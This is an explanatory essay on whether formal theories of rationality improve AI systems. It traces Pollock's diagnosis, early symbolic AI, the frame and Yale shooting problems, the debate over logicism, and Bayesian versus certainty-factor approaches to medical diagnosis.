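# Can formal theories of rationality be implemented to improve AI systems?

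## The claim that AI lacked a theory of rationality

A formal theory of rationality is an account, in logic or mathematics, of how an agent ought to form beliefs and choose actions. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, firm, robot or program. The theory consists of norms, which are rules such as "do not believe a contradiction" or "choose the action with the best average result". Many of these norms are older than the computer, so the people who began to build artificial intelligence in the 1950s could either write them into their programs or write whatever seemed sensible for the task and judge the program by its results.

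John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thought that AI researchers were stuck because they had mostly relied on what seemed sensible. *How to build a person* (Pollock, 1989) argued that the obstacles to building a person were essentially philosophical, and that the goal should be a physical system that mimics human rationality. Rationality was central because Pollock defined a person as anything whose inner states match up with ours in such a way that, interpreted through that match, it is mostly rational (quoted in Banaji, 1992, *The physical and mental bases of thought*). On this view, building a person is "essentially, a computational task", as a critical notice in the journal *Dialogue*, *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), summarized the thesis.

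In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock (1995) argued that AI's progress had stalled because its builders relied on unformulated intuitions about rationality. The philosopher David Hitchcock gave the fullest statement of this diagnosis in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (1999), writing that Pollock blamed the broken promises of strong AI, the project of building machines that literally think, on the lack of a "computationally implemented general theory of rationality".

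The argument depends on the word "general". On his university home page, *John L. Pollock*, Pollock granted that "untutored intuitions" about what is rational allow limited progress. A chess programmer knows roughly what a sensible move looks like and can write that knowledge in, case by case. But an agent for all kinds of environments will meet situations its programmer never considered, and Pollock thought the programmer then needs a general account of how the agent should draw conclusions and make decisions.

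Pollock also claimed that a theory of rationality is wrong if nobody can build a working agent on it, in a passage of *Cognitive Carpentry* reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*. He had two reasons for linking theories to programs, and they support different conclusions. The first is that programs help test theories. In *Epistemology*, an interview about his career, Pollock reported many cases in which rules that looked right in simple examples gave absurd results in examples too complicated for people to work through in their heads. So in 1985 he started to run his rules as a program, OSCAR. The need for testing is a good reason to implement a theory, but it doesn't show that an unimplementable theory is false.

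To support that, Pollock needed his other reason, which was that he wanted norms for real agents. Philosophers often hold that an ideal agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Pollock argued that real agents need not do this because they cannot. Readers who accept that inference will accept his condition on theories, but those who use norms to measure how far an agent falls short have no reason to accept it.

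### Logic, probability and expected utility

The norms in this debate fall into three families, of which the logical family is the most familiar. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), a survey by the computer scientist Jon Doyle, gives two ordinary cases of breaking a logical norm. In the first, a person asserts both *p* and not-*p*, and so has inconsistent beliefs. In the second, a person asserts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but refuses to accept *q*, and so rejects a sound inference, one in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

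These norms leave much undecided. Suppose someone believes "the fault is in the pump or the valve" and also "the fault is not in the pump". On the version of the norm that Hitchcock discusses, this person must either add the belief that the fault is in the valve or give up one of the two earlier beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. Logic also does not determine which inferences are worth making. Doyle summed up the only guidance that a purely logical view of thinking offers a reasoner as "If it's sound, do it!" A reasoner can soundly infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" from "it is raining", and can keep making inferences of this kind forever.

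Probability theory adds degrees of belief. Its norm for learning from evidence is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. In an example from Pollock, a patient's symptoms give him a 0.6 probability of having a disease. People with these symptoms who test positive on one test have the disease with probability 0.7, and those who test positive on another have it with probability 0.75.

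Such numbers could come from a group of 1,000 patients with these symptoms, 600 of them ill. Suppose the first test is positive for 420 of the ill patients and, wrongly, for 180 of the 400 healthy ones. Then P(E | H) is 420/600 = 0.7, P(H) is 600/1,000 = 0.6, P(E) is (420 + 180)/1,000 = 0.6, and the rule gives 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.7. If the second test is positive for 480 of the ill patients and 160 of the healthy ones, the same calculation gives 0.75.

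If the patient tests positive on both, the laws of probability allow the probability of disease to be anything from 0 to 1, as Pollock pointed out, even though intuitively it should go up. This is because the figures for the separate tests don't determine how their results overlap. The usual solution is to assume conditional independence: once we know whether the patient is ill, learning the result of one test doesn't change the probability of a positive result on the other. On that assumption, 336 ill patients (70% of the 480) and 72 healthy ones (45% of the 160) test positive twice, and the probability of disease is 336/408, or about 0.82. If instead both tests react to the same substance in the blood, and their positive results overlap as much as the counts allow, 420 ill and 160 healthy patients test positive twice. The probability is then 420/580, or about 0.72, slightly lower than for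 the second test alone.

Pollock derived a formula for such cases and argued that it is reasonable to expect the value it yields unless one learns otherwise. For this patient it also yields 0.82, because it is algebraically equivalent to Bayes' rule with conditional independence. With twenty tests, a doctor who assumes independence needs only forty frequencies, instead of one for each of more than a million combinations of results among the ill and as many again among the healthy.

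Neither logic nor probability covers how to decide what to do. Reviewing *Cognitive Carpentry* in Times Higher Education's *We have the technology* (1996), the AI lecturer Jocelyn Paine gave the example that if water and liquid radium would do a job equally well, nobody would call it rational to fetch radium instead of using the nearest tap. Both plans reach the goal, so an agent that considers only whether a plan reaches its goal has no reason to choose one over the other.

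The economic norms supply a theory of rationality. They start from the agent's preferences, which must meet two conditions. Given any two alternatives, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it must like C at least as much as A. A theorist can then assign each alternative a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent wants that alternative. For actions with uncertain results, the theorist needs utilities that can be added and averaged. The norm is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. In Doyle's example, an action has a .1 probability of an outcome with utility 5 and a .9 probability of one with utility 7, so its expected utility is .1 × 5 + .9 × 7 = 6.8. The agent should choose this action over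 a certain utility of 6.5, even though it will end up with 5 one time in ten.

This is a substantive claim about how to act, and in his draft book *Rational Cognition* Pollock admitted that it had not seemed obvious to him as an undergraduate. He thought that people come to accept it by reflecting on actual decisions and seeing that it gives answers they find rational. So Pollock's theorist still relies on intuitions, but uses them as data for checking a general rule, while the programmer Pollock complained about builds them directly into the program.

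The families can also conflict. Suppose an engineer uses 100 premises to deduce how big a girder must be, and is 99% sure of each premise. The result follows logically from the premises, but if they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is .99^100, or about .37. Hitchcock reports that Pollock used this case against the view that a belief's justification is its probability, since on that view nobody could justifiably build a bridge. A Bayesian might reply that the engineer should add a safety margin. Either way, a researcher who wants to give a machine a theory of rationality has to choose one, and AI could have had one such theory while lacking another.

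### Norms as standards and norms as procedures

A norm can serve as a standard for judging behaviour or as a procedure that a program runs. Doyle drew this distinction for economic norms. An explicitly rational agent calculates and compares the value of its alternatives, while an implicitly rational agent picks the best one without doing so. Doyle's example is a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes. The traveller may choose well every time without weighing the alternatives. Even a fixed rule that always gives the same answer is implicitly rational whenever that answer happens to be the best one.

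Doyle added that designers who apply the economic theory in AI normally try to avoid explicitly rational procedures because they expect implicitly rational ones to need less computation. Pollock partly agreed. An agent that had to reason about what to do with its hand on a hot stove would be burned before it decided, so he gave his ideal agent "quick and inflexible" modules for such cases, which slower reasoning could overrule.

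Behaviour that fits a norm of rationality does not prove that the machine uses that norm internally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Foundations of Rationality* notes that rational models of the mind tend to succeed best for vision and motor control, which are fast and involve no deliberation, as when people reach for a cup without working out an expected utility.

Pollock's claim that AI lacked a theory of rationality has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the people who build an AI system need an explicit theory, perhaps only to check that their shortcuts give good answers. In the strong version, the program needs the theory too and must reason by it at least some of the time. Pollock held the strong version, but much of the evidence that seems to support it supports only the weak one.

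### Three claims in one diagnosis

"AI stalled for want of an implemented theory of rationality" sounds like a single claim. It contains three:

1. *Historical cause:* AI stalled because its builders had no explicit theory of rationality.
2. *Computability:* a computer can run such a theory, on problems of realistic size and in time to act.
3. *Improvement:* a system that implements the theory does better than an otherwise equal system that doesn't.

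Any of these claims could be true without the others. AI might have stalled because computers were slow, even if Bayes' rule would have improved every program that used it. A theory might also be implemented successfully without affecting anything users care about.

The historical claim would be stronger if projects had failed at decisions that a theory would have guided, and recovered once their builders adopted one. It would be weaker if projects with an explicit theory got stuck in the same places as the rest, or if the field later moved ahead without one. According to Doyle's survey, much AI work had followed the "logicist" view, on which logic *is* the theory of ideal thinking, so a large part of the field did have an explicit theory. But he also wrote that little of the work outside that tradition discussed rationality explicitly or used the mathematics of rational choice, which is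 close to Pollock's complaint. Early AI's problems may also have other explanations: too little knowledge, too little computing power, the wrong norms or no way to learn. Or the mistake may have been the attempt to formalise at all, a view for which Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

The best evidence that a theory of rationality is computable would be a running program that applies the whole theory to hard cases quickly enough to be useful. The best evidence against it would be a proof that no program can do so, or that every program would take too long. But if, as Pollock held, a theory that can't be implemented is therefore incorrect, a failed implementation only rules out one candidate and can't count against the claim that the correct theory is computable. That claim can be tested only if the theory is named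 first. Pollock did this for expected utility. On the OSCAR project's website, Pollock called the search for optimal plans in the real world "completely intractable" and proposed a different theory of decision.

*Cognitive Carpentry* (1996), a review of the 1995 book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, observed that the project is feasible only if its conception of rationality fits the programmer's tools, which makes rational agents "algorithmically specifiable rule-followers". Pollock's condition was only a necessary one, so if human rationality is something else, a program that runs well could still embody a wrong theory.

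The cleanest test of improvement would compare two systems with the same knowledge, data and computing power, only one of which follows the norm. Better performance by that system can be attributed to the norm only if the gain remains when the other system gets the same extra computing time.

But whether a theory of rationality makes an AI system better depends on what "better" means, which differs between the two kinds of agent that Pollock distinguished. Goal-oriented agents have a narrow job to do and may do it in any way that works. "Anthropomorphic" agents, such as OSCAR, help people to think and decide, so they must be rational by human standards. Implementing the norms of rationality is nearly guaranteed to improve an anthropomorphic agent, because following them is part of what "better" means for it. Whether the norms help a goal-oriented agent is an open question, and most of the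 systems that AI researchers compare with one another are goal-oriented.

Human standards also may not be the best ones to copy. Pollock thought of a theory of rationality as a description of know-how that people already have, much as linguists think of a grammar. Hitchcock objected that evolution does not guarantee that this know-how is any good, and that human reasoning may contain parts as useless as the appendix. Pollock's partial answer was to treat rationality as a solution to a design problem and ask what any agent would need to cope with its surroundings. He allowed that a designer may depart from the human pattern. For example, psychologists had reported that people have a built-in rule for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but none for inferring not-*p* from not-*q* and "if *p* then *q*", and Pollock saw nothing wrong with giving a machine both.

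## What early symbolic AI had and where it failed

Early AI had an explicit theory of how an agent should decide what to do, although few researchers worked on it. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. Its user would state facts and a goal in a formal language, and the program would deduce conclusions from them and carry out any command it deduced.

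McCarthy's example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to go to the airport. He wrote sixteen premises for it, including that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk anywhere in the home and drive anywhere in the county. The last premise connects reasoning with action: if a sequence of actions that is possible now leads to something the agent wants, do the first action in the sequence. The program can deduce from these premises that walking to the car and then driving leads to the airport. It can then deduce the command "do(go(desk, car, walking))".

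That last premise is a crude norm of rationality in a form that a program could run. If there were a second car at home, and similar premises about it, the program could deduce a command to walk to either car, with no basis for choosing the faster one. Paine's example of water and liquid radium exposed this gap. McCarthy also left open how the program should find the sixteen relevant premises in its memory and how it should guide the deduction once it had them. Applying the deduction routine to everything in memory would take too long.

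McCarthy and Patrick Hayes developed the idea in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Their "reasoning program" looks for a strategy it can prove will reach its goal, then executes that strategy. They also put a condition on philosophical theories much like the one Pollock later proposed in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995). They wrote that a theory of knowledge "must be rejected as too vague" unless someone could, at least in principle, build a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it.

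Their theory was based on logical norms, and they gave two reasons for not attaching a probability to every sentence. It was unclear how to do this for sentences containing "all" or "some", and the numbers needed were not ordinarily available. They agreed that the formalism would eventually need statements about probabilities. A few medical diagnosis programs already used probabilities.

So Pollock's historical claim is false of McCarthy's group, but it fits the rest of the field better. McCarthy and Hayes observed that most work in AI had gone into methods for finding solutions, and little into representing the world so that solutions follow from the facts. As late as 1983, Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, reported in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* a common complaint among outsiders, and some insiders, that AI had no theory "worthy of the name".

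In the 1960s McCarthy's group had a formal theory but was behind the others, which suggests that the lack of a theory wasn't what held AI back. Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) records that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes were still working on their notation, which they called "far from epistemological adequacy". The comparison isn't quite fair, since everyday life can't be reduced to a handful of rules, as checkers can. But the trouble McCarthy and Hayes ran into came from the theory itself.

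### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes described the world in a notation they called the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. A *fluent* is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(*p*, *a*, *s*) stands for the situation after person *p* does action *a* in situation *s*. A typical law is that if *p* is at a safe in situation *s* and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from *p* opening it with the key.

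McCarthy and Hayes tried the notation on a telephone call, in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it. The premises were that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, that the other person is listed in the book and is at home, that the caller knows a number after looking it up, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. These premises don't imply that a conversation starts, because they leave open whether the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number and whether the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both facts by hand, which they called "quite ad hoc".

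The frame problem arises because ordinary logic doesn't let a program conclude that something stays the same after an action unless a premise guarantees it. With *n* actions and *m* fluents (properties that can change), a programmer might have to write *m* × *n* statements that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. A household robot with 20 actions and 30 fluents could need up to 600 such statements, and each new action could add another 30.

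The telephone example also raised what researchers call the qualification problem. Someone may have torn out the page, the number may be a misprint, or the phone system may be out of order. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such exceptions and saw that they could always think of more, so no premise could exclude them all. They suggested writing that dialling *normally* starts a conversation, and letting the program assume that it does unless told otherwise. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

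### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Around 1980 several researchers developed formal systems for reasoning about what is normally true. Raymond Reiter's default logic lets a program draw a conclusion if it is consistent with everything else the program can derive. For the frame problem, he proposed the rule that if a property holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it holds afterwards, the program concludes that it does. That single rule would replace the robot's 600 statements. McCarthy's version, circumscription, has the program assume that as few things as possible are abnormal. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle devised a third system. In all three systems, a new premise can make the program withdraw an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

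This is defeasible reasoning, which Pollock had been publishing on since 1967. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he pointed out that AI researchers had rediscovered it because of the frame problem, without knowing the philosophical literature. That is good evidence for his diagnosis, since AI researchers had got stuck on a question about rational belief that philosophers had already begun to answer. But he also admitted that philosophers had looked "only casually" at the logical structure of such reasoning, so AI researchers who had read them would not have found a theory ready to program.

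The new systems soon failed on a very small problem. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Steve Hanks and McDermott, who were both at Yale, described a man and a gun. Someone loads the gun, waits a while and then shoots the man. Hanks and McDermott used four axioms:

1. At the start, the man is alive.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the man is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
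4. Any fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Circumscription then keeps the abnormalities to a minimum. Everyone who hears the story expects the man to die. But two histories satisfy the axioms with a minimum of abnormality:

| | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Man alive | Man alive |
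| After loading | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Man dead | Man alive |
| Abnormality | The shot ends the man's life | The wait unloads the gun |

Every history must contain at least one abnormality. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded after the loading. If it is still loaded after the wait, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes the wait abnormal, because a fact that held before the wait no longer holds. Each history in the table contains exactly one abnormality, so both have the minimum possible.

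Reasoning backwards from the end of the story produces the unintended history. If the shot is normal, the man survives it, so by axiom 3 the gun can't have been loaded when someone fired it. But it was loaded before the wait, so the wait must have been abnormal. Circumscription doesn't favour reasoning from the beginning instead, so it allows both histories. The program may conclude only what holds in both, so it can't determine whether the man is alive or dead after the shot.

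Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own. People evidently prefer the history in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, and two colleagues had already proposed logics that could express this preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion". They meant that the researchers had first decided which conclusion was right and then found an axiom that yields it. Other cases would need other criteria. Even this criterion fails if several years pass between the loading and the shot, because it would then be reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

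McCarthy wasn't worried. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that solve the problem. A solution with practical uses took longer, according to *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* by Vladimir Lifschitz, who worked on several of the repairs. In 1987 researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults, which suggested writing the effects of actions as one-way rules. Ordinary logic lets one infer from "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills" that if the man survives, the gun wasn't loaded. This backward step produced the unintended history, and a one-way rule doesn't permit it. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, because no rule unloads it, and the man dies.

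By 2001 engineers had used Reiter's rule in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle's crew could still manoeuvre the craft if several parts of its control system failed. Lifschitz explains that the rule suited this job because flipping a switch had a simple direct effect and a string of indirect ones, and it was hard to list in advance everything each action might change.

The frame problem fits Pollock's diagnosis best. The program had few facts to consider and gave the wrong answer because its norm of reasoning was wrong, and researchers made progress by finding a better one. Pollock later offered his own solution in OSCAR. But it took 32 years to get from the telephone example to the Shuttle program, and much of the help came from programming languages and fast problem-solving software rather than the theory of knowledge. The rest of AI also did not have to wait for a solution.

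Pollock could answer that McCarthy's group got stuck because it had the wrong theory. But if he can give this answer whenever a project fails, the historical claim becomes as hard to test as the claim about computability.

### McDermott's critique of logicism

By 1987 McDermott had given up on the programme he had helped to build. His *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published that year with replies from other researchers, criticised logicism for treating most reasoning as deduction. Logicists wanted to write down what a program must know before writing the program, which makes sense only if the program can use much of that knowledge through deduction. McDermott denied that it can: "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions." For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it came to be empty has not deduced the explanation.

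In *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), David Israel of SRI, a research institute in California, compared McDermott to a defrocked priest, though one "too reasonable" to have turned against logic altogether. Israel thought the first thing to settle was what logicism is. The other replies show why, since the respondents defended or attacked quite different things under that name.

McCarthy defended a modest version in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*. He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. Suppose someone wants to measure the height of a building with a barometer and a watch. They can use common sense to decide to drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, and to choose the formula distance = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The rest is deduction,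 and a fall of three seconds gives a height of about 44 metres. McCarthy thought planning works the same way. Within a simplified model of the situation, one does something very like proving that the plan will succeed, but choosing the model and trusting it take other kinds of reasoning.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a set of unsigned notes in McCarthy's files, asks instead which inferences can *usefully* be carried out by deduction. People could see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles long before anyone could deduce it. Once geometry became a deductive science, a machine could make the inference too. On this view, no one has yet done for common sense what Euclid did for geometry, so we should expect slow progress. That may be right, and it would justify patience, but it isn't evidence that common sense will ever become a deductive science.

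Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox PARC thought that McDermott hadn't gone far enough. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), they argued that logic helps a reasoner only by making explicit whether each step is sound. It does not generate or rank possible next steps. They would use search methods guided by knowledge to find a line of reasoning, and then use logic to present it so that people can check it. They also rejected the plan of writing the knowledge down first, because in their experience much of what an expert knows is in no textbook and emerges only when the expert works with a "stupid" program and sees what it gets wrong.

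Doyle's reply to McDermott comes closest to Pollock. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott but thought he had missed the underlying mistake, which was that logicists treat reasoning as a structure of beliefs to fill in. For Doyle, reasoning is something an agent does. It takes time and can be used well or badly, so one should ask whether an inference is rational as well as whether it is deductive. The answer depends on more than beliefs, since two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations". Doyle likewise reinterpreted defaults as preferences for making certain assumptions, and argued that a computer can work with them on this reading. McDermott had complained that a computer could not work with defaults in nonmonotonic logic.

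In his 1992 survey, Doyle argued that the rule "If it's sound, do it!" is flawed because a worthwhile inference and a worthless one can have exactly the same logical form. A program that deduces until it reaches an answer or a deadline will solve one problem and fail on another that looks the same to its users. A better reasoner would sometimes see that an answer will take too long, reply "I don't know" at once and spend the time on a question it can answer. To do this, it must estimate how likely a line of thought is to succeed and how much the result would be worth. These estimates are the probabilities and utilities of the economic theory of rationality.

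According to Doyle, the work of AI researchers outside the logicist camp had the same gap. Newell had proposed a "principle of rationality": if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Like McCarthy's sixteenth premise, the principle gives no guidance when two actions both lead to goals. Newell added principles for such cases and acknowledged that they ultimately lead to the economic theory. Doyle thought Newell kept the bare principle as his foundation because most AI systems ignored the problem of choice in the same way.

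If Doyle was right, AI had a theory of which inferences are sound but not of which are worth making. This diagnosis is more precise than Pollock's, but Doyle supported it only by argument and didn't document any projects that stalled for this reason and then recovered.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that the programs didn't know enough. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued this in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), and the field's history supports them. Bobrow and Stefik recalled that in the 1970s many researchers expected to find a general search method powerful enough to make machines intelligent, but no one found one. Expert systems, programs that apply the specialised knowledge of people such as doctors and engineers, did begin to solve hard problems, and it became clear that their power came from that knowledge rather than from search.

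Missing knowledge explains the failure of early machine translation better than Pollock's diagnosis does. According to Dreyfus, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it by the mid-1960s, and it had the "most unequivocal failure" of any area of AI. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had shown why with the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate "pen" correctly, a translator has to know that boxes fit into playpens but not fountain pens. A norm for weighing evidence would be of little use to a program without facts about the sizes of boxes and pens.

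If AI had lacked only knowledge, however, supplying it should have worked. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* reports that Cyc has often drawn harsh criticism for unimpressive results despite its huge resources, and adds that a machine also needs some mechanism for applying what it knows. This only weakly supports Pollock, because Cyc did have rules of inference and its defenders could always say that it needed more facts. The Yale shooting problem is clearer evidence, because it involves few facts and people who hear them easily find the answer.

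The mathematician James Lighthill offered another explanation in his 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. If the household robot with 20 actions considers every plan of ten steps, it must examine 20^10 plans, or about ten trillion. At a million plans a second, this would take about four months, and examining every plan of eleven steps would take more than six years.

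The history of computer chess supports Lighthill's view and is awkward for Pollock's. Researchers already had a theory of the best move, which was to follow every line of play to the end and choose the move that does best against the best replies. The theory is explicit and complete, but far too slow to run. Newell and his colleagues wrote a chess program that used rules of thumb to cut down the search, and Dreyfus reported that it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in 1960. Programs later improved enormously, in large part because search became faster. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

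A defender of Pollock could fairly reply that a full theory of rationality would also cover how to decide with limited time, as Doyle wanted, but would then be conceding that computing power was part of the problem. Lighthill's explanation works less well for the Yale shooting problem, which has only three actions in a fixed order, and for "The box was in the pen", which has only a few possible readings.

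Lighthill thought the search was too big, but Dreyfus thought people don't search at all. A chess player notices the promising part of the board without counting out the moves, an ability Dreyfus called "fringe consciousness". He thought programs also leave out people's ability to tell the essential from the accidental and to tolerate ambiguity. If skill works like this, writing down its rules is a mistake, whether the rules are rough intuitions or a polished theory. As evidence, Dreyfus pointed to early success followed by sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

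Much of that record fits Pollock's diagnosis equally well, because most of the programs relied on rules of thumb. The two men disagree about what would have happened with a proper theory. In one of Dreyfus's own examples, the program built on a good theory did better. Newell and his colleagues' Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb, proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Hao Wang's program, which instead used a systematic method from logic, proved all 52 in less than five minutes. The two programs ran on different computers, so the comparison was not controlled.

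Dreyfus was closer to right about tasks such as translation and pattern recognition, which people do well without being able to say how. He was wrong, though, that progress on them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers now do both, using programs that learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. McCarthy and Hayes had considered a broadly similar route, simulating natural selection, which they allowed might produce intelligence without anyone having to understand it. They thought it "dangerous", because a program that its designer did not understand might get out of control.

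The last rival approach is based on the view that an intelligent machine doesn't need a central reasoner. From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT out of layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, and another made it wander when nothing was in the way. The robots had no central store of facts about the world and no planner. Brooks thought a robot should look at the world instead of keeping a description of it.

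The frame problem hardly arises for a robot of this kind, because it can check with its sensors whether the telephone is still on the table and needs none of the 600 statements. Brooks can therefore explain why McCarthy's approach was so laborious when insects, which presumably don't prove theorems, move around easily. Pollock would have agreed up to a point, since his ideal agent also had quick modules for urgent cases. Doyle counted such robots as well-chosen bundles of habits, and habits can be implicitly rational. The robots are evidence against the strong version of Pollock's claim, that the program itself must reason by the theory. The weak version still holds if the designer needs a theory to choose the habits, but Brooks could do much of that by watching whether the robot bumped into things.

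A system can't observe what hasn't happened yet. The Shuttle's crew needed to know, before touching the switches, whether flipping them in a particular sequence would work with parts of the control system broken. A machine that answers such questions has to represent what each action would change and what it would leave unchanged, so its builders face the frame problem again.

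## Controlled comparisons in medical diagnosis

Early AI projects differed in so many ways that no one can tell from their record what a theory of rationality adds to a program. Medical diagnosis allows a cleaner test. In the 1980s, researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California applied several rules for combining evidence, including Bayes' rule, to the same pathologist's knowledge and compared the resulting diagnoses. The first diagnosis programs had used Bayes' rule, but by then it was unfashionable in AI.

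### The first Bayesian programs

Applying Bayes' rule to diagnosis without simplifying assumptions would require too many probabilities to be practical. A patient may have any combination of diseases, and each combination may produce any combination of findings, so 50 diseases and 100 yes-or-no findings would require about 10^45 numbers. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed two assumptions that make the problem manageable: the patient has exactly one of the diseases, and the findings are conditionally independent given that disease. Researchers call the resulting method simple Bayes, and its critics called it "Idiot's Bayes". It needs only 5,049 numbers for the same example: the probability of each finding given each disease, and the frequency of 49 of the diseases, since the fiftieth follows from the rest.

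In the 1960s and early 1970s, Homer Warner wrote a program of this kind for heart disease, Anthony Gorry for kidney failure and Tim de Dombal for acute abdominal pain. The programs used an explicit theory of how to weigh evidence, and they ran on the computers of the day. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that most of the early programs did well and that several diagnosed more accurately than experienced doctors. De Dombal's program averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%, according to *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991).

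Researchers still gave up the approach. The early programs covered small fields, and critics expected the errors from assuming that findings were independent to grow as the fields did. One group's simple Bayes program did become markedly less accurate as the number of findings increased, and the group traced the loss to findings that were not independent. Related findings, like two tests that react to the same substance in the blood, repeat much of the same evidence, and simple Bayes counts it twice.

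Other reasons had little to do with probability. The programs were awkward to use and fitted badly into a doctor's working day. AI researchers had also begun to write expert knowledge as if-then rules, which looked flexible and easy to read. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz add that many of these researchers knew little about probability and decision theory or weren't interested in them. This seems to resemble Pollock's complaint, but in this case the theory already existed and had worked.

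### Certainty factors

The best-known rule-based program was MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis. The group first meant to attach ordinary probabilities to its rules. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Edward Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group to say whether it was modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the group replied it was doing neither. It wanted a program that performed well and that doctors could understand.

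What they attached to the rules instead was a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far a rule's conditions should lower or raise belief in its conclusion. One rule, which *Details of the Consultation System* gives in English, applies when an unidentified organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. It concludes with a certainty factor of .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them by this formula:

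X + Y(1 − X)

Two rules with factors of .8 therefore give .8 + .8 × .2 = .96.

Heckerman found a meaning for the formula in probability theory. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), he showed that the MYCIN group's definition of the certainty factor contradicted the group's formulas for combining certainty factors, and he proposed defining it through the likelihood ratio instead. The likelihood ratio L of a finding is how many times as probable the finding is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If L is at least 1, the certainty factor is (L − 1)/L. If L is below 1, it is L − 1.

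Suppose two findings are each five times as probable in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Each has a certainty factor of (5 − 1)/5 = .8, and MYCIN combines them to .96. Under Bayes' rule, independent findings multiply the odds of the disease by their likelihood ratios, so the two together have a ratio of 5 × 5 = 25. The certainty factor for 25 is 24/25, which is also .96. The two methods agree for any two positive factors because a finding with likelihood ratio L has a certainty factor of 1 − 1/L, and MYCIN's formula multiplies the 1/L terms.

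The translation also covers a later repair to MYCIN. The program originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total to .999, and a single opposing rule with a factor of −.8 would then cut it to .199, just under MYCIN's .2 threshold for considering a conclusion. This sometimes led to wrong inferences, so Bill van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. The example then gives .199/.2, or .995. In Heckerman's terms, the supporting evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the opposing evidence a ratio of .2. Their product is 200, which also corresponds to a certainty factor of .995.

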